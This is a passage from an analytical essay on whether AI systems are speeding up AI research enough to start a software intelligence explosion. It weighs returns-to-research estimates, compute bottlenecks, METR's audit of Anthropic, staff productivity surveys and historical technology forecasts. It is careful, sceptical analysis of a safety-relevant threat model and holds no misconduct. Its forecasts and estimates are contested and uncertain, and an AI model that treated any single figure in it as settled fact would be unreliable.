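| r = 1.3 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 16.7 |
| r = 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| r = 0.7 | 4 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 13.1 | 17.7 | 57.2 |

At r = 1.3, each doubling takes 85 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4 months, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within a finite time of 4 / (1 − 0.852), or about 27 months. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes a third longer than the last. Progress may still surge at first, because switching from human to automated researchers can suddenly multiply research effort, but the boost fades as ideas get harder to find.

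The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, and both r and λ affect how fast. If λ were 0.5 and r were still 1.3, the 27 months would become 52.

Real software cannot double in efficiency forever. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that after full automation, efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching effective limits. They equate this range with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. The lower limit, six orders of magnitude, is twenty doublings. The r = 1.3 example would reach it in 26 months, only about a month before the equation reaches infinity.

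Time also limits growth. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time needed for each pass through the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. In the r = 1.3 example, the tenth doubling takes less than a month, much less than a present-day training run. Companies can improve existing models without training new ones from scratch, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go. They add that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. For all these reasons, r must eventually fall below one. The practical issue is whether r is above one now, and how long it would stay above one.

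### Estimates of the returns to research

The best-known evidence on returns to research comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort also rose while research productivity fell in every other industry they examined.

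The chip figures imply an r well above one, even though people often cite this result as evidence against an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings. Over the same four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times, at roughly one doubling every two years, which makes r about five. Chips did not set off an explosion because people still had to do most of the research and build the factories. For labour alone, r would be lower, since chip research used more equipment as well as more people. So ideas can get much harder to find without ruling out an explosion.

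For software, researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research labour. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduces one such study, in which Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) estimated returns in computer chess among other fields. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made later estimates for branches of AI, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared several kinds of software. Tadepalli gathers the results and adds his own:

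| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

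Most of the central estimates of r are above one, but most of the ranges also extend below it. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. They start from a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, so progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

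They also explain why r might be lower than this. The historical data cover a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains that researchers credit to better software may have depended on larger machines. Ho and Whitfill count researchers by who has published papers, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields and may distort the result in either direction. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, and including these would raise r.

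Tadepalli objects to an assumption behind most of these studies, that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. His model separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does with a given amount of computation on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, leaving less computation for each. In his model, an explosion requires returns above one on both efficiency and capability.

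Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is comfortable, at 3.45. It relies on METR's time horizons, so it would be too high if horizons are growing more slowly in real research than on METR's tasks. Efficiency is borderline, as the table shows. The computation needed for a fixed result fell about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges, and 49 per cent of them produced an explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The variation with efficiency is more informative. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth did. Companies could settle more of the disagreement by publishing how quickly their models are getting cheaper to run than by publishing any other single figure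 in his model.

These estimates mostly concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people still do some of the work. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, which they assume are about 1; the proportional rise in research effort from each extra ECI point; and the 6.5 ECI points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds one, which requires each extra point to raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent or more.

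The observed figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview, which works out at 9 per cent a point over 16 points. Cunningham and his colleagues think that even this is too high, because people overrate their own productivity and labour is only one input to research. But the effect was growing over the period, so the latest models may add more than the 9 per cent average. In a note for METR, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

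The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more sceptical in the autumn of 2026. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, as the history of chips shows.

### When experiments need scarce computers

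Most of the estimates in the table measure research effort by counting people, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 and that experiments used most of the rest. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of automated researchers would rise sharply while the number of chips stayed the same.

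How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose labour and experiments contribute equally, so that research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of compute. Quadrupling labour then only doubles research effort, and the returns to labour alone are about half of r. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, which cuts the returns to about a third and puts them below one. Even the highest central estimate in the table, 1.89, would fall to about 0.63. Progress would still speed up when AI took over the work, but the acceleration would not sustain itself.

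The limit is tighter if research cannot do without a minimum of experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula in which a number ρ measures how easily one input replaces another:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments and L is labour. When ρ is negative, unlimited labour cannot raise R above a fixed multiple of its starting value. That multiple is two at ρ = −1 and about thirty at ρ = −0.2, the case that *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines. Research thirty times as fast would do a year's work in 12 days, so a shortage of compute could guarantee that an acceleration eventually ends but still allow research to speed up greatly first.

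The data do not yet show whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled figures on labour and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute replace each other fairly easily. In a second model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and labour and compute are complements, so a shortage of compute would hold research back. Better algorithms don't solve this problem, because they reduce the compute an experiment needs but also enlarge the training runs that experiments have to match. Researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from very small ones, which counts in favour of the basic model.

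Past software gains may also have depended on ever larger machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for basic training improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If some new algorithms help only at larger scale, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could discover them but be unable to use them. They also note that the gap may instead exist because companies looked for algorithms that suit large machines as their own machines kept growing.

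A feedback loop can also stall because AI is good at only some kinds of improvement. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many agents work on it. If AI quickly exhausts such gains while other parts of research still depend on people, progress will speed up for a while and then return to the pace of the slowest part. Cunningham and his colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and consider it likely.

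### From a doubled pace to tenfold researchers

Others calculated what an acceleration would require, but Cotra started from one that had apparently happened, the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic, and used it to estimate how much AI had sped up the researchers.

Better software is only one source of progress. If training compute supplies between a third and a half of normal progress and keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because of uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it. She then assumes that labour and experiments are similarly important, so the labour speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

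Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, the necessary uplift is about tenfold. She calls this very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold. A tenfold uplift in her sense is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, rather than gained nine colleagues. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

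Her extrapolation to superintelligence also requires the effect to compound, and a doubled pace doesn't show that it will. Her assumption about experiments makes today's uplift look larger, but it also weakens the feedback loop. If labour is only half of research effort, each further gain in labour produces less software progress, and the central estimates of r for language models and computer vision fall to between 0.6 and 0.95. At those values, AI could give Anthropic a large one-time speed-up without starting an explosion.

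The staff's own reports, which rose from fourfold with Mythos Preview in April 2026 to about twelvefold in the autumn, allow another rough check. On the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a tripling of total research effort would meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration if it came within about seven ECI points. If labour is half of research effort, a tripling of labour would have to come within three and a half points. Both reports are informal, so the comparison is inconclusive, but the loop seems to have been stronger in the autumn than the 9 per cent average suggests.

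METR's finding is also evidence about how much a shortage of compute limits progress. If labour and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other as ρ = −1 implies, no amount of AI labour could more than double the pace of software progress. Cotra's calculation requires an increase closer to two and a half or three times. If AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, the compute bottleneck is probably not as severe as ρ = −1 implies.

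### Whether more agents bring more progress

Naam uses the same economic model as Cunningham and his colleagues, but his shortfall is five to ten times, while theirs is less than twofold. They used engineers' estimates of their own uplift, while Naam draws heavily on OpenAI's records of what its researchers did. In those records, researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. If that relation held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens.

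These striking figures do not show that the extra AI work was wasted. If chips limit the number of experiments, more AI labour cannot raise that number much, but it may help by improving the choice of experiments or the analysis of their results. The number of experiments would then reflect scarce compute more than the value of AI researchers. This is only a partial rebuttal, because scarce compute also weakens the feedback loop.

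In a later essay, Naam considers the idea that companies could run millions of AI researchers in parallel. Chan and his colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast (λ = 1.40). The experiments Naam reviews show much smaller gains. More agents solve many separate problems faster, but on harder problems the benefit of adding agents shrinks quickly and sometimes disappears. The clearest evidence from larger teams suggests that each doubling of agents adds at most a fixed gain.

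Returns like that would stop the feedback loop from speeding up progress, though perhaps not immediately. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 50 per cent more research than the last, while each doubling of the number of agents adds one unit to research output, so that output goes from 1 to 2 to 3. If the first doubling takes four months, the next six take 3, 3, 3.4, 4, 5.1 and 6.5 months, so the first year would look like the beginning of an explosion.

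Defenders of the explosion can answer that Naam's criticism of λ matters less than it seems to. Historical data mainly determine r, the ratio of λ to β. If adding researchers has always helped less than Chan and his colleagues assume, ideas must also have been getting harder to find more slowly to produce the observed progress. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 32 months instead of 17. But this reply works only if adding AI agents has the same effect as adding human researchers did. The historical data cover human teams of ordinary size, and copies of one model may produce ideas too similar for a million of them to be worth much more than a thousand.

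Another reply is that the number of agents is the wrong thing to measure. Each new model is more capable and cheaper to run than the last, and Cotra describes researchers who work faster, which helps even with problems that have to be solved one step at a time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields AI systems can check their answers and practise thousands of times. In mathematics, he says, AI went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on that problem, which concerned the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Naam responds that this figure shows only how many agents OpenAI ran, and that someone still has to measure what each additional one contributed.

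AI companies could measure how much extra labour speeds up research when compute is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, and suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. If teams with ten times as many agents made little more progress than others with the same chips, Naam's case would be much stronger. A large difference would favour Cotra's, especially if it persisted after the teams had used up the easy improvements.

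## Evidence from inside the AI companies

AI companies are in the best position to know whether AI is speeding up their research, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on what the companies chose to tell them. That changed somewhat in autumn 2026. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that progress there had doubled in speed. OpenAI and Google published records of how often AI agents succeed at their researchers' everyday tasks, and Naam used these records to criticize the growth charts.

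### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. TheZvi quotes a list of the data METR could consult, which included staff surveys, headcounts, spending on AI agents, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

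METR's main measurement uses AECI, an index of benchmark performance. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, one year brings about as much progress on benchmarks as two years did before, with a range of 18 to 34 months.

After weighing all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team. According to TheZvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had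 expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The estimate depends heavily on the newest models. Anthropic's figure, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training ended between July and October. TheZvi concedes that with the public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos Preview was a level shift, meaning a single jump with no other change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models continued the faster climb, which makes a single jump less likely, but outsiders cannot test them.

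METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months and found no serious shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. The finding is weak evidence against a plateau at Anthropic before late 2027.

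### Other explanations for the faster pace

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration in AECI ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. METR got 1.9 using Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 using models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the change. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own series is the better guide.

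Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, since a company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting proven methods. METR also thinks that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look impressive by comparison. But catching up cannot explain fast progress that continues after a company takes the lead. Anthropic had the leading model on METR's time-horizon chart in February 2026, and it finished training the three unreleased models months later.

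More computing power is another possible cause of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but more staff, more experiments or higher spending in general may still have contributed. Naam cites the economists Garicano and Imas, who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration but do not settle how much AI contributed.

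METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research.

The 80 per cent figure is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace, so how much AI speeds up the company depends on the size of that increase. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace had risen to only 1.3 times the old one, AI would make the company about 1.2 times as fast, and if it had tripled, about 2.1 times.

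Anthropic reports how fast its research is compared with what it would be without AI, rather than compared with its earlier speed. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times.

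METR thinks "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold that its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". The figure of 1.7 is slightly below a doubling, but METR's range is wide enough to include Cotra's view.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Its agreement with Anthropic let the company redact anything that was not public, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that some of them depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like.

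TheZvi infers that METR has a stronger case than it was free to publish. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Even a reader with the full report might end up with a range as wide as METR's.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks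 METR worries about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

McCandlish's defence is reasonable but incomplete. Competitors would want to copy a method that doubles the pace of research, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like evidence of rapid progress. Outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction protects safety or the business.

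Later assessments may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems on 15 October under a separate agreement. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

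### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which grades its AI research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. By August 2026, 26 per cent of the work had reached that level, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but no area had reached AL5.

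Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures. His forecast, which TheZvi quotes, is that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Growth in the AL4 category is a weaker basis for a forecast than benchmark scores. A task enters the category when Claude crosses a threshold, so a modest improvement can move many similar tasks at once, and the remaining tasks may be much harder. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work.

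A 26 per cent share of work led by Claude would not by itself explain a doubled pace. If the index reflects working time, and the work Claude leads now takes people no time, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling would have to come from AI's help with the other three-quarters of the work. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement to METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

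### What people say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff report a much larger uplift, twelvefold, in informal polls and interviews with people using the company's most capable internal model. That is twice the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

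METR's caution comes partly from an experiment it ran in the spring of 2025, which Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks, most an hour or two long, from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers recorded their screens as they worked and afterwards estimated how much time AI had saved them.

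Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but tasks took them 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

This result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, they had only moderate experience with AI, and they knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add. The experiment is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR ran another trial in late 2025, but such experiments have become hard to carry out. Thomas Kwa of METR says developers came to prefer working with AI so strongly that a randomised trial was no longer possible. Their preference suggests AI had become more useful to them, but it doesn't show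 how much more.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They reported a median threefold gain in speed from using AI, but a median gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on how the question was worded. METR distinguishes the two because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. For example, someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not have been worth a week of work.

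The survey's lower figures may still be too high. METR's own employees, who know the 2025 trial best, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied.

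Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar problems. In a May review, METR (2026) found that a survey in the company's February risk report gave little evidence about risk because its sample was small and its questions were coarse and poorly framed. After staff reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that employees who had thought carefully would put the gain closer to 1.5 times.

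Kwa tried to avoid relying on opinions by starting from how much code people produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In a standard economic model, their output is then multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

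The result barely depends on how well extra code can substitute for thinking or running experiments. If it substitutes poorly, researchers shift their time away from coding, so an eightfold increase in code means AI must have made coding extremely fast and freed many hours for other work. If it substitutes well, researchers spend more time coding, so the same increase requires a smaller gain in speed.

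The main uncertainty is whether the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about two after a correction of that size and an allowance for AI helping less with important code. He settles on roughly 2.5 for mid-2026 and notes that others at METR disagree with him.

Kwa's figure is for individual researchers, and a company's progress also depends on its computers. Using a formula from Greenblatt, he calculates that researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research and development. Cotra's estimate from METR's finding was about ten times. The doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a wide range of gains in researchers' productivity.

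A twelvefold gain would still be surprising if it applied to the work researchers did before AI. They would have to finish a year's work in a month, which is possible only if the parts that AI cannot speed up used to take less than a twelfth of their time. Choosing research directions and judging results probably took more than that. The figure is easier to believe as a gain in speed on the tasks people now choose to do. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed, and the ratio of speed to value in METR's survey also held for them, the gain in value would be between 5.6-fold and 8-fold.

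### Success on OpenAI's and Google's own tasks

In September OpenAI published monthly success rates, from January to July, for its internal agents on tasks of different lengths. Google released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In November OpenAI extended its series and revised its method. From these figures, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The companies' benchmark scores, converted by his rule of thumb, imply tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long at Google (roughly six hours).

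Before making the comparison, Naam raised OpenAI's figure. Some agents had failed because researchers gave them ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, or because their tools malfunctioned. He says that uncertainty about this adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much, but an 80 per cent horizon is very sensitive to such failures. Suppose that on solvable tasks a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 100 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 20 minutes, a typical ratio in METR's data. Adding tasks that nobody could solve has the following effect:

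| Share of unsolvable tasks | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured 80% horizon, in minutes | 20 | 14 | 9 | 4 | none |

If 15 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable, the model has to complete 80 of every 85 solvable tasks to reach the 80 per cent target, which it can do only when the tasks are very short. If 20 per cent are unsolvable, it cannot reach the target however capable it is.

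A task's length also depends on who is timed, which matters at least as much. METR times capable newcomers, while a company's own researchers know their code and their problems. Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers. A tenfold difference would reduce his gaps to about three and four. METR found a factor of 5 to 18 on its own code, which would put the real gap anywhere from about two to eight.

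Some of the remainder probably comes from differences between benchmark tasks and researchers' actual work. A benchmark task has a clear goal, includes the necessary files and ends with an automatic check, whereas a researcher's request may leave out much of what the researcher knows, and the goal may change when the first results come in. Another part may come from Naam's conversion, which extends a relation observed on METR's tasks to models at or beyond the limit of what those tasks can measure.

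A fourfold gap is two doublings, or about eight months of progress at METR's recent rate. Naam recognises that exponential growth can quickly close even a much larger gap, so his case depends more on the growth rate. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

A change in what researchers ask agents to do could explain slow growth. If researchers assign vaguer and more ambitious work as agents improve, the success rate on tasks of a given length will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Expert timing and a constant share of unsolvable tasks cannot explain slow growth, because each shortens every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. But researchers may also have learned to avoid requests that agents handle badly, which would make growth look too fast.

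OpenAI's figures for longer tasks suggest a quicker pace. If success falls with task length as it does in METR's data, the rise from 23 to 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October implies that the horizon grew 3.4-fold in seven months, doubling every four months. This calculation doesn't refute Naam, because it uses a single band of task lengths and covers a different period from his. Both trends could be real if agents now complete many more long tasks but still fail about as often on short ones. That would greatly help researchers who check the results, but would be much less useful to companies that want to leave agents unsupervised.

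### Fast progress on tests, slower progress on ordinary work

The evidence from Anthropic and the records from OpenAI and Google could all be accurate, because they concern different companies and quantities. METR measured how quickly scores rise on well-specified tasks, while Naam measured how much of their ordinary work researchers can delegate and expect to be completed. An AI company's test scores could start rising twice as fast without the company coming much closer to automating its researchers' jobs.

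Agents that are reliable for only 16 minutes could still speed up research considerably. A researcher can divide a problem into short pieces, give them to several agents at once, discard the failures and decide what to try next. AI then shortens nearly every stage of a project without completing one alone. The speed of the people who divide the work and judge the results will eventually limit the gain, unless AI learns to do those parts too.

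According to METR, AECI could exaggerate Anthropic's progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, but the estimate could also prove too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. Naam's figures cannot settle the question for Anthropic because the company has not published comparable records of its agents' success by task length.

Such records would help show which of the two trends matters more for research. If Anthropic's agents also proved reliable for only a few minutes, and that time was growing slowly, its rising scores would be of little use in predicting when AI could take over the work. If they were reliable for several hours on similar tasks timed in the same way, Naam's figures would mainly show that OpenAI and Google were behind.

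## How fast growth ended, or did not, in earlier technologies

The AI companies' records cover only a few years, too few to show how long fast improvement usually lasts. Older technologies have longer histories, and many also improved exponentially for a time. A single case proves little, since airliners suggest a plateau and computer chips suggest the opposite. Several research groups have therefore collected data on dozens of technologies and tested simple forecasting rules on all of them.

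### What happened across many technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules for forecasting cost on data from 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, covering periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted each rule to the cost and production figures up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

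Moore's law and Wright's law forecast almost equally well because production also tends to grow exponentially. Suppose a product's cost falls 10 per cent a year while cumulative production doubles every two years. Each doubling then brings a 19 per cent fall in cost, and both laws fit the same history. Their forecasts differ only if production growth changes. If production began to double every four years, Moore's law would still predict a 10 per cent fall each year, but Wright's law would predict about 5 per cent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later tested both laws and also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law made a large error, the other usually erred in the same direction. In AI, capability and spending have also grown together, so the trend alone cannot show how much progress would continue if spending grew more slowly.

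Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. The expected squared error then grows in proportion to

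τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. For a six-year forecast based on three yearly changes, the shocks contribute 6 and the trend contributes 12, so two-thirds of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the true growth rate. METR's fast trend since 2024 also covers only about three years.

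Farmer and Lafond then made some 6,400 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they corrected for this, the formula matched the errors well at almost every forecast length. The table applies the corrected formula to solar modules, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates from 33 yearly price changes.

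| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast, as a share of today's price | 90% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| Range with a two-thirds probability | 78–105% | 38–97% | 18–76% | 4–43% |
| Chance that the price is above today's | 26% | 14% | 8% | 4% |

The range of likely prices widens with time, but the chance of no progress shrinks because the trend adds up faster than the errors. A forecaster can be fairly sure that modules will be cheaper in ten years, but not whether the price will have fallen by a quarter or by four-fifths. Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few of their records were long enough to test this.

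Progress looks less smooth when measured by performance instead of cost. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) followed the best product on sale for 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, monitors, printers and car batteries. They held back the last five years of each record and tried to predict them. When the models used only the past record, an exponential curve had nearly twice the median error of a forecast of no further change. Three kinds of S-curve also did slightly worse than the no-change forecast. The most accurate model was the researchers' own, in which performance stays flat for a while and then jumps by an irregular amount.

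Sood and colleagues tested their own model on a fairly small sample, but they had good reason to expect technologies to improve in steps. They estimated that the average wait between improvements was 15 months for magnetic storage, 14 years for gas-discharge lamps and almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs, so "no change" is often the right five-year forecast for a light bulb. Their results do not contradict those of Nagy and colleagues, because a manufacturer may cut the cost of a product for years without improving its best model. They do mean that a few flat years are weak evidence of a plateau in a technology that normally advances in steps.

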